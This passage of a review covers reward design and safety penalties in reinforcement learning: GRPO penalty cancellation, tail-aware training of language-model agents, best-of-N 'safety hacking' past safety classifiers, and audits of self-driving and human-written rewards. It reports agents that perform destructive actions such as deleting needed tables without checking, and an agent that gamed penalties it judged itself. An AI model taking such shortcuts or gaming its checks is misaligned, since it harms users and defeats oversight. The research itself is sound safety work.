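- Some hopper and walker recordings mix many styles of behaviour. These offer several ways to survive, and agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the true one.
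- CQL, a popular offline algorithm, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every set of recordings for the two-legged walker.

An agent that learns by trial and error lacks this protection because it has to explore unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues also warn that if recordings are biased in the wrong direction, even a correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

These experiments still depend on safety information from people. Someone decided what counts as a fall and stopped the recording there, which has much the same effect as listing a failure state. This dependence is even clearer in the paper's direct test of safety on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. The researchers deleted every recorded step with a cost above zero, which they could do only because the benchmark's designers had already defined the cost, and then ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The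 agents performed about as well as the best specialised method for each task and mostly incurred low costs, except in tasks that involved following a circle.

Recordings can still protect against harms that nobody listed. Suppose human couriers record thousands of delivery trips and none crosses a garden. A pessimistic robot trained on those trips will stay out of gardens even if its designer never thought of them. But if even one courier in 20 cuts through the flower beds, the garden route is in the data, and the robot can choose it because it earns a reward of 9.5 instead of 8. Li and colleagues conclude that a larger and more varied set of recordings can do harm when the reward is unreliable, contrary to the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible.

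### What only the experimenter can measure

A designer who saw only Hao's results at the training size would have had no warning of a problem. With 30 mm pillars, arms with the proximity penalty succeeded in 94.3% of trials and arms without it in 92.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap of 80 percentage points appeared only because Hao knew that pillar size mattered and tested wider pillars. In Osei's grid, the sensor gave both trained agents a final score of 23, and only the separate count of deliveries distinguished them.

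Real designers have no such count for a harm they have not thought of. These experiments can show that a particular error leads to a particular behaviour and how much a given repair helps, but not how often designers make that error, because the researchers introduced it deliberately.

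## Experiments with language models and software agents

A language-model agent can do serious harm with one command, for example by deleting a database table that another team still uses. Many developers train such agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which changes how a penalty works because it scores attempts relative to each other. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive score makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did, and a negative score makes it less likely.

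### Why a larger penalty does so little

Suppose a group of eight attempts contains seven successes that each earn 1 and one violation that earns −P. The average reward is (7 − P)/8, so the violation lies 7(1 + P)/8 below it. The standard deviation is √7(1 + P)/8. Dividing the violation's deviation from the average by the standard deviation cancels the penalty and gives a score of −√7, or about −2.65, whether P is 1 or 1,000. *TAP* includes a more general proof that, if the other rewards differ, the score of a lone violation in a group of G attempts approaches −√(G − 1) as the penalty grows.

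The penalty can still affect the scores of the other attempts. Suppose the agent can check for hazards before acting, but checking reduces its reward by 0.3. In each group below, the agent checks in one attempt and acts directly in the rest.

| Group of eight attempts | Acts directly, succeeds | Checks first | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harm, with a reward of −1 | 0.44 | −0.02 | −2.62 |
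| One harm, with a reward of −8 | 0.39 | 0.29 | −2.64 |
| No harm | 0.38 | −2.65 | – |

The eightfold penalty barely changes the score for harm. It raises the score for checking, but not above the score for acting directly without causing harm. When no attempt in a group causes harm, the attempt that checks earns the lowest reward and scores −2.65, as low as a harmful attempt scores in other groups. No penalty can change that score, because no attempt in the group incurs one.

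If acting directly causes harm 10% of the time, about 48% of such groups contain no harm. The lone check averages about −1.0 across all groups, even under an infinite penalty. Without standardisation, any penalty above 2 would make checking the better choice. Larger groups weaken this effect because fewer of them are free of harm. With 32 attempts per group, the number used in *TAP*, the lone check averages about +0.1 under an infinite penalty, so a huge penalty favours checking only slightly.

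### Harmless requests with hidden hazards

*TAP* introduces SafeTask, a set of 1,295 tasks in which the user's request is harmless but about 12% of episodes contain a hazard. In one task, the user asks an agent to retire three old price tables. Usually nothing depends on them, but in the risky version a nightly job still uses them, and they hold 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The agent could discover this with a single tool call. It can finish the task in two calls without checking, while the careful route typically takes seven.

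The researchers also adapted CAPE-Bench, in which tasks come in pairs. The two tasks in a pair differ only in a hidden fact, such as who owns a file, that determines whether the requested action is allowed. The researchers trained three open models with four to eight billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of risky episodes that ended in harm.

| Method | SafeTask: Qwen3-8B | SafeTask: OLMo-3-7B | SafeTask: Gemma-3-4B | CAPE-Bench: Qwen3-8B | CAPE-Bench: OLMo-3-7B | CAPE-Bench: Gemma-3-4B |
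|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 50.6 |
| Instruction to be careful | 85.5 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 51.4 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 98.6 |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 | – | – | – |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 | – | – | – |
| GRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 99.1 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 | 71.5 | 67.6 |
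| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 25.4 |

GRPO made every model more dangerous than it was before training. Multiplying the penalties by 8 lowered the harm rate by only three to five percentage points, and the agents did not check more often. The version with a Lagrange multiplier, which raises the weight on harm while the harm rate is above its limit, was no better for Qwen3-8B on CAPE-Bench. Training lasted only 20 to 40 steps, which may have been too few for the multiplier to grow.

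The design of the benchmarks partly explains why plain GRPO failed. The researchers set the rewards so that acting directly earned more on average than checking, by 0.10 on CAPE-Bench and by 0.03 to 0.30 on SafeTask. GRPO therefore learned the behaviour that the reward favoured, just as the delivery robot takes the short route when the crash penalty is below its break-even value. For two of the models, every SafeTask request also included the instruction to "do it with as few tool calls as possible". An eightfold penalty would normally reverse such a preference, but it hardly changed the behaviour, and this result is more informative than the failure of plain GRPO.

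### Training for the worst attempts

Tail-aware post-training (TAP) changes what training maximises but keeps the penalty the same. In the paper's worked example, acting directly has a 10% chance of losing 1.5, while checking first always loses 0.3. The average loss from acting directly is 0.15, so a method that maximises average reward skips the check. A cautious user might still prefer the certain loss of 0.3, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their average loss.

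The method represents this caution with a formula from expected utility theory, which values an uncertain reward r at (1/β) log E[e^(βr)]. Here β is negative, and a more negative β means more caution. With β = −2, acting directly is as bad as a guaranteed loss of 0.53, so checking is the better choice. *TAP* describes β as the user's risk aversion, but the researchers used −2 throughout and did not measure any user's preferences.

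During training, TAP handles each group in three steps:

1. Standardise the rewards, as GRPO does, to get a score zᵢ for each attempt.
2. Give each attempt a weight wᵢ proportional to e^(βzᵢ), with the weights adding up to 1. The worst attempts receive most of the weight.
3. Use 1 − G·wᵢ as the attempt's new score.

In the group above where harm earned −1, the harmful attempt now scores −6.9 and the check scores 0.96, up from −0.02. A direct success scores slightly more, at 0.98, but the seven direct attempts, including the harmful one, average −0.14, so training now favours checking.

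Attempts become more alike as training proceeds, so the differences between their rewards shrink. Unless the rewards are standardised first, the weights become nearly equal and the method turns back into GRPO. When the researchers removed this step, harm on SafeTask rose to 99.6% for Gemma-3-4B.

In a group without harm, the same weighting works against caution, because the attempt that checks is then the worst one and scores −6.9. This may partly explain the difference between the benchmarks. On CAPE-Bench, the researchers drew the risky version in 40% of training attempts and reweighted the results to represent a rate of 10%, so practically every group contained a hazard. On SafeTask, they kept the natural rate.

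Qwen3-8B achieved its 0.0% result while still completing 94.9% of the safe tasks, compared with 85.9% after GRPO. It asked for permission in almost every episode. But the test used only 32 task pairs from four templates, which the researchers had selected because the untrained model already took the careful route at least occasionally. On the price-table task, the same model trained with TAP caused harm in all three risky episodes. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, except TAP's result for Qwen3-8B on SafeTask, which averages three runs.

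TAP also needs a reward that penalises harm. A program scores each SafeTask episode by rules written for that task. If the rules did not count the 1,126 lost prices, deleting the tables in two calls would earn one of the highest rewards in the group. TAP would then reinforce the deletion, because its caution about low rewards does not protect against harm that is highly rewarded.

### Penalties attached to single actions

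If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every GRPO score is zero and the agent learns nothing. This is common early in training, when all attempts fail, and late, when all succeed. Li and Shi add penalties, which give the agent something to learn from because some attempts incur them and others do not. A program checks each action against fixed rules, subtracts a penalty for a forbidden action and adds a credit for a required one. It applies these to the text that produced the action rather than to the whole attempt, and standardises them separately from the task reward so that neither signal outweighs the other.

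Li and Shi tested this method on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer system. Over five runs with a four-billion-parameter model, the average number of violations per episode fell from 3.71 to 0.66. Productive commands rose from about 4 to 13 per episode, so the agent did not reduce violations by doing less. It completed about 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still have to test the method on a model that usually succeeds.

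In a different experiment, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems and penalised failed proof steps, so the penalties had nothing to do with safety. Agents trained on penalties alone stopped succeeding, which Li and Shi call the "inaction trap". Adding a credit for progress fixed this in only one of three runs. The experiment shows how penalties can stop an agent from succeeding, but not how often safety penalties do so.

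Besides keeping the task reward and penalising specific actions, Li and Shi recommend two further rules:

- **Reward the compliant action too.** A penalty discourages one action without indicating what to do instead. When they removed the credit, agents learned to comply more slowly and less reliably.
- **Make sure that the agent sometimes complies early in training, and that it cannot game the test.** Training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. Li and Shi therefore include a few scripted demonstrations of compliance.

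Li and Shi support the use of demonstrations with a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it did not do both, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. With a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time. This suggests that demonstrations could help agents that rarely check for hazards, although Li and Shi did not test them on tasks like those in SafeTask.

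The warning about gaming is based on an experiment in which the model judged its own actions. It flagged every violation, and about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. When Li and Shi used these judgements as penalties, the agent averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. With fixed rules, it averaged 0.38 violations and completed 33% of tasks. Li and Shi call the fixed rules decisive in every run, but the success rate had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points over three runs. One run that always succeeded and two that always failed would produce this mean and standard deviation.

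Fixed rules can also be wrong. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before making a change led the agent to stop making changes. Rules derived from the airline's policy avoided this, but the agent still did no better on average than with the task reward alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which of the permitted changes the customer wanted, and such rules do not cover that. Li and Shi wrote all their penalties by hand and list discovering forbidden actions automatically as an open problem.

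### A penalty with a best value

The size of a penalty matters more in preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers instead of on scored attempts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, used about 27,000 pairs with a label for which answer was more helpful and a label for whether each was safe. Their objective subtracts a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer is proportional to

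(original probability) × exp[(r − C·s)/β],

where r is its helpfulness, s is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and β here controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. The penalty divides the odds of an unsafe answer by e^(C/β), so an infinite C would eliminate unsafe answers.

A very large C makes some updates explode and others vanish. Nguyen and colleagues therefore build part of the effect of a large C into the data. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two so that the model learns to prefer the safe one. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They then train with a moderate C.

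The experiment tested eight values of C, from 5 to 50, on a model with half a billion parameters. Small values left the model helpful but only marginally safer. A value of 30 gave the best balance between helpfulness and safety. At 40 and above, the model became more cautious and less helpful without giving safer answers. The delivery robot's crash penalty has a similar useful middle range.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the best value of C can vary with the model, the data and the method of evaluation, so 30 is not a general recommendation. The best value may also depend on their training's cap on the size of each update. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, the safety term at C = 30 multiplies the ratio in the loss by e³⁰, or about 10 trillion.

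Errors in the labels also carry over into training. Suppose both answers in a pair are harmful, but the labeller misses the harm in the less helpful one. The swap then makes that answer the preferred one, and training teaches the model to give it, more strongly when C is larger.

### Unsafe answers that pass the safety check

Developers often replace human labels with a learned safety model, which also makes mistakes. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study a system that generates N answers, discards any that such a model rejects and returns the remaining answer that a separate reward model scores highest. This process involves no training, so any change in safety comes from selection alone. The paper calls it *safety hacking* when the chosen answer passes the safety check but is unsafe.

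The risk depends on which accepted answers get the highest scores. Suppose 1% of all generated answers are unsafe, pass the check and score higher than any safe answer could. The system returns one of them whenever at least one appears among N generated answers. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if unsafe accepted answers are sufficiently more common than safe ones at the very top of the reward scale.

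Good average accuracy does not prevent this. For any small share ε of unsafe accepted answers, they construct a case in which the typical errors of both models shrink in proportion to √ε, yet a search over a few times 1/ε answers still finds the error with high probability.

In a simulation, the safety model correctly accepted 39% of answers, wrongly accepted 1% that were unsafe, and correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's scores were five times as noisy for the unsafe accepted answers as for the safe ones, so a few unsafe answers scored very highly. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one answer to 99.96% with 8,192. When the scores for both groups were equally noisy, the rate fell to zero by 32 answers. A larger search therefore makes the outcome less safe only when the reward model tends to give its highest scores to unsafe answers that the safety model accepted.

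The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a safety model, and used a different classifier to decide which accepted answers were unsafe. Safety hacking rose from 9.1% for one answer to 13.4% for 256 with the Beaver reward model, but fell to 6.8% with the Skywork reward model.

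The reward models Beaver and Skywork ranked the same answers after the same safety check. With 256 answers, the system lacked a safe accepted answer in only 1.6% of cases. An unsafe answer outscored the best safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Testing only the safety model would not have revealed this difference. With a second safety model and Beaver, the rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%.

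Wachi and colleagues also propose choosing at random among the accepted answers, with a limited preference for high scores. This caps the risk at a level that does not grow with N. In the simulation, it kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N. It cannot remove unsafe answers that have already passed the check, and it is not always safer than taking the highest-scoring answer. With Skywork, it led to safety hacking in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for the highest-scoring answer.

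The classifier that decided which answers were unsafe also makes errors, so some of the measured cases may only be disagreements between two imperfect models. The theory also assumes that the system generates each answer independently. Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods that repeatedly steer towards high scores could amplify the errors more, but they did not test this.

### How far the results generalise

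All four papers give reasons not to rely on a larger penalty. GRPO cancels most of the increase, and preference optimisation becomes less effective once the penalty exceeds a certain value. In Li and Shi's experiments, penalties failed when they targeted the wrong actions or were used without a task reward, and a larger penalty would not fix either problem. In best-of-N selection, a penalty for unsafe answers would not affect those the safety model wrongly accepts. Each method also needs a person, a rule or a model to identify the harm, and none of the papers tests a harm that its safety signal omits entirely.

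The arithmetic of GRPO applies to models of any size, but the measured rates are much less likely to carry over. TAP lowered harm by 31 percentage points for one model on CAPE-Bench and by only 3 points for another on SafeTask. Li and Shi expect the mechanism, but not the numbers, to transfer to deployed agents.

The models had between half a billion and 30 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far more capable. A more capable agent might check for hazards without being trained to, which would give GRPO more examples of careful behaviour to reinforce. The agent might also be better at finding high-reward actions that the designer forgot to penalise, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt observed in simulations.

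The benchmarks also make caution easier than it often is in practice. Every SafeTask hazard comes with a tool that reveals it and a way to finish the job safely. A language model wrote the tasks, and the training and test tasks cover the same ten kinds of hazard. An agent that learns to call the right tool before deleting a table may not have learned to notice a danger that no tool reveals.

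## Studies of how people write reward functions

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually added errors to the reward deliberately. Other researchers have examined published reward functions or watched people write new ones to learn which errors designers make on their own. Most of their subjects were academics or students, so error rates may differ at companies that deploy robots.

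### An audit of self-driving research

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail and wrote to their authors for missing information, because only one of the ten described its task completely. They could score only nine of the ten reward functions, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth task.

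The total reward under each reward function was estimated for three drives: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked, though practically everyone would prefer a parked car to a certain crash. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, so a fairer count is six of eight.

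The table shows five of the nine.

| Task | Penalty for the collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving with turn commands | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turning at an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about 2,326 | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

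The effect of a penalty depends on how fast the car earns reward. At the intersection, where completing the turn earns 1, a penalty of 10 makes crashing worse than staying parked. The same penalty is far too small at the roundabout, where the car earns 4.9 every tenth of a second and recovers the penalty in about 0.2 seconds of driving. In the task with turn commands, a penalty of 100 equals the reward from 0.17 seconds of driving at 60 km/h. The CARLA reward gives 1 for every metre of progress, and its penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for driving 0.02 mm.

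A completed trip earns the most in every row, so a capable agent trained on these rewards still has a reason to avoid collisions. The flaw matters when the alternative to a crash is waiting. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) gives the example of an obstacle blocking the road. A human driver would wait, but the agent may drive into the obstacle because the penalties for lost time add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

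### How many crashes a reward allows

Two of the nine reward functions passed this test, but the test only asks about a crash that is certain. Real driving involves a small risk of a crash on each trip, so Knox and colleagues also calculated an *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. If p is the share of drives that succeed, the indifference point is the value of p that satisfies

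G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a drive.

Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 100, a drive that ends in a crash halfway earns −100, and parking earns 0. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), where p is the probability of completing the trip. This gives p = 0.5, or one completed trip per crash. The car covers 10 km on the completed trip and 5 km before the crash, so it crashes once every 15 km on average. A car that crashes once every 20 km would therefore earn more by driving than by staying parked.

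A designer who wants at least 500,000 km between crashes needs a much larger crash penalty. The car must complete 49,999.5 trips per crash, so the total reward for a crash must be about −5 million to cancel the reward from all of them.

In general, the number of completed trips per crash at the indifference point is

(G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(completed) − G(parked)).

At the intersection this is 9.1/1.8, or about five trips per crash. Each trip is only about 20 metres long, so driving earns more than parking if the car goes at least 0.11 km between crashes. The reward for driving through a crowd has a collision penalty of more than 2,000, but its threshold is only 25 completed trips of 40 metres per crash, or 1.02 km, which was the strictest of the nine.

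Knox and colleagues compared these figures with the real crash rates of US drivers. As a very lenient standard, they estimated the crash rate of a 16- or 17-year-old over the legal alcohol limit at 37 times the usual rate for that age group. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would earn as much reward by driving as by staying parked.

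These are rough estimates. Knox and colleagues assumed a trip of 1 km when a paper gave no length, and they ignored discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. The figures for human drivers include only crashes that the police recorded, while a simulator can count every bump. These differences could change the result severalfold, but they are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. The cars were research projects, and nobody proposed putting them on the road with these rewards.

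Designers also have a practical reason to keep penalties low. An untrained car crashes constantly, so if the penalty for each crash is 5 million, the car may correctly learn that, at its current skill, it scores better by not moving. It then stays parked and never improves, much as the agents in the Doom tasks did under a limit of zero.

Knox and colleagues reply that this problem concerns how to train the car and should not change the definition of good driving. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer can choose a penalty suitable for real roads, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the chosen value as the car improves, which leaves the final objective unchanged.

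The reply is sound in principle, but they did not show that such training succeeds, leaving that to future work. A penalty in the millions would also add a lot of noise to the agent's estimates. A designer could instead set a cost limit directly at the target of one crash per 500,000 km, but the training algorithm would still have to measure a rate that low.

### Hints, omissions and later rewards

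Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. This kind of reward shaping can speed up learning but can also penalise the safer choice. One paper subtracted 0.01 for every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues examined eight of these 13 papers in detail, and none separated the hints from the actual objective. Five of the eight did not report the total reward their trained cars earned, so if a car drives badly, a reader cannot tell whether training fell short or the reward favoured bad driving.

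Even an apparently simple reward term can fail to match people's preferences. If a designer rewards a robot taxi for the share of the route it covers, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway earns the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose expressing all outcomes in money, so that designers can add them without inventing weights. Some of these prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

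Later reviews describe what driving rewards contain, which is weaker evidence than scoring them. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the simplest safety term was still a fixed, hand-set penalty that is the same for a slow bump as for a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. Most of the papers they reviewed added the terms together, and nine left out passenger comfort. They found only one general method for checking a reward, the set of tests that Knox and colleagues had proposed, and considered some of those tests impractical to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving.

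*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several reward terms that apply before a crash, such as penalties for a short time to collision. These resemble the proximity penalty that kept Hao's robot arms away from the pillars. Another term gives a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car could presumably also receive.

The same arithmetic applies to newer reward functions. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, after which it can keep driving. A car that hits another vehicle and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get by staying parked. Driving scores higher than parking on average as long as the car has fewer than 1.33 collisions per completed trip.

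*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets a larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist (−15) than for hitting a vehicle (−10). The reward for arriving is 25, so on these numbers alone, one arrival outweighs hitting one pedestrian. However, the reward is only part of a method designed to control risk, so the numbers do not show how dangerously the car drives.

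A low penalty can also be deliberate. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw each car's collision weight at random between 0 and 1 so that the cars share a simulated road with a varied set of drivers, some of whom have little reason to avoid a collision. An auditor would need to know this purpose before calling the low weights a mistake.

### Thirty people and four numbers

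Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, which Hayes and colleagues criticise. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

The researchers then watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants came from four US universities, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a training algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud while working.

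The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One correct choice is a reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

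Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, so even a perfectly trained agent would do worse than it could in some layouts. Twenty-five of the rewards were correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 people therefore wrote a reward that was right for the easy layout and wrong for the hard one, and testing only on the easy layout would not have revealed the error.

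The main cause was a habit of judging each state by itself. About 83% of participants asked how good it was to be in a state and assigned a number to match. One of them reasoned that having neither need was best, having both was worst, and being free of thirst mattered more than being free of hunger. This led to the following reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
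| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number looks reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum over the whole episode. If it stays at the water and drinks, it is hungry but not thirsty and earns 0.3 per step, or about 60 over 200 steps. If it sets out for food nine steps away, it has a 39% chance of arriving before it becomes thirsty. If it becomes thirsty first, it cannot eat and loses 1 on every step back to the water. The best policy under this reward is to drink for the whole episode and never eat.

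Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5. This reward function failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

The same habit may explain some of the driving rewards. A car that earns a reward of 60 for driving at 60 km/h collects it ten times a second, so a collision penalty of 100 is much less severe than it looks beside a single reward of 60. This explanation is a conjecture, because Knox and colleagues did not record how the designers had reasoned. Booth and colleagues studied only one small task with no safety penalty, and experienced engineers might do better than students with an hour to work. On the other hand, the reward function for a real robot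 has many more than four numbers to set.

### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

Designers who use trial and error can also overfit a reward to the training algorithm they use. Booth and colleagues looked for this in the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layout. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward worked better than the final one with at least one algorithm.

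The threshold for this kind of overfitting was low. An earlier reward counted as better than the submitted one if it produced 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, an average of four more per 200-step episode. With several rewards and three algorithms to compare, some differences of that size are likely even for a careful designer. But some differences were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward that averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode under one algorithm and submitted another that averaged 0.2.

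Stronger evidence comes from experiments without participants. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, then repeated this with other settings. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When they changed the learning rate, it was 0.11.

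The researchers also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that participants had written. With one reward function, agents trained with DDQN spent about 46 steps per episode without hunger, while agents trained with A2C spent almost none. These scores cover all of training, so they partly measure how fast an agent learns, not only how well it behaves by the end.

A team that has tuned a penalty until its robot behaves well therefore cannot assume that the penalty will still work with a different algorithm. Tests with the old algorithm provide little evidence about how the robot will behave with the new one.

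Participants made their task harder by adding hints to the reward. All the available algorithms could learn from the simple correct reward, but 97% of participants used a more elaborate one.

### Tools that compare a reward with human judgement

Most people find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to assign numbers to them. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) use such comparisons to score a reward function before any training. An expert compares pairs of recorded behaviours, and the *trajectory alignment coefficient* measures how often the reward function ranks each pair the same way as the expert. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 complete disagreement.

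In their driving example, a completed trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above parking, although most people would rather park. These four options make six pairs, and the reward orders five of them as most people would, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

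The score does not measure how serious the one error is. Another reward might order everything correctly except for ranking parking above a safely completed trip. It would also score 0.67, but the resulting car would be useless rather than dangerous. A designer who cares about safety has to check which pairs are wrong as well as the score.

In one study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. They also seemed to decide faster with this help, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison left out the time an expert would need to rank the recordings. The ranking in this study came from the task's own performance measure.

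A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the score helps people set reward weights themselves. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. Five saw only the total rewards for each pair of recordings, while six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained with the first group's reward functions landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for the second group's.

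This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The reported spread suggests that one person in the first group wrote a reward that nearly always worked, while the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. The "domain expert" whose preferences the participants had to match was one of the researchers. The score also saved little work, since participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also propose learning the weights directly from the comparisons.

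Both studies gave participants all the terms they needed for the task, so they tested for wrong numbers but not for missing terms. If no recording shows a robot driving through a garden, a reward that ignores gardens can still score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend comparing recordings that differ widely in behaviour, which makes an unlisted harm more likely to appear in one of them.

He and Dragan (2021) describe an earlier tool in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. They had 14 robotics experts write rewards for a simulated car that must merge into another lane. The tool treats each written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and works out which other rewards are also plausible. It then proposes a new traffic scene that should best distinguish between them, and the designer revises the reward after seeing how the car behaves there.

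Each expert went through four rounds with this method and with two simpler ones, one that chose scenes at random and one that chose the most crowded scenes. He and Dragan then tested the final rewards in new scenes and counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The proposed method led to the fewest violations on average. Crowded scenes were less useful, probably because the experts had already dealt with that kind of difficulty in earlier rounds.

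In some of the most revealing scenes, the car broke none of the rules. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle, which the experts rated as bad driving although near misses were not on the list of violations. A score calculated from listed violations would miss such a harm, but a designer who watches the car can notice it and add a term for it. This works only if the simulator includes the harm. He and Dragan note that their method needs a set of scenes that covers what the car will encounter after deployment.

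Two other proposals apply while a designer is still writing the reward. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software to search a formal model of the car and its reward for cases in which other rewards offset the penalty for unsafe behaviour. If it finds one, the designer can correct the reward before training starts. This check targets the flaw in most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues scored. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts earlier, with a description of the task that the designer turns into basic objectives. The designer then chooses measurable quantities that capture those objectives and fits the weights to people's preferences. Writing down the objectives first could expose an omission, but only if the designer thinks of the missing objective at that point.

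### Language models as reward writers

Language models can now carry out the trial and error themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that compares methods of this kind on simulated robots. Most of the methods repeat four steps:

1. A language model writes several reward functions as computer code, working from a description of the task and often from the simulator's source code.
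2. A program trains a policy under each one.
3. The method grades the policies, using either the benchmark's own score or a model that looks at images of the robot.
4. The language model revises the most successful reward.

The candidate rewards that a language model writes can differ greatly in how well they work. In one run of a method called Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Language models' rewards typically lead to much higher scores than rewards written by people, but they have a similar form. Most are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, as human designers do.

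The researchers also tested 30 ways of improving the procedure, such as showing the language model a summary of earlier results. Only four clearly helped. Many of the failed ideas were the researchers' own, so here too experts' intuitions about what would work were unreliable.

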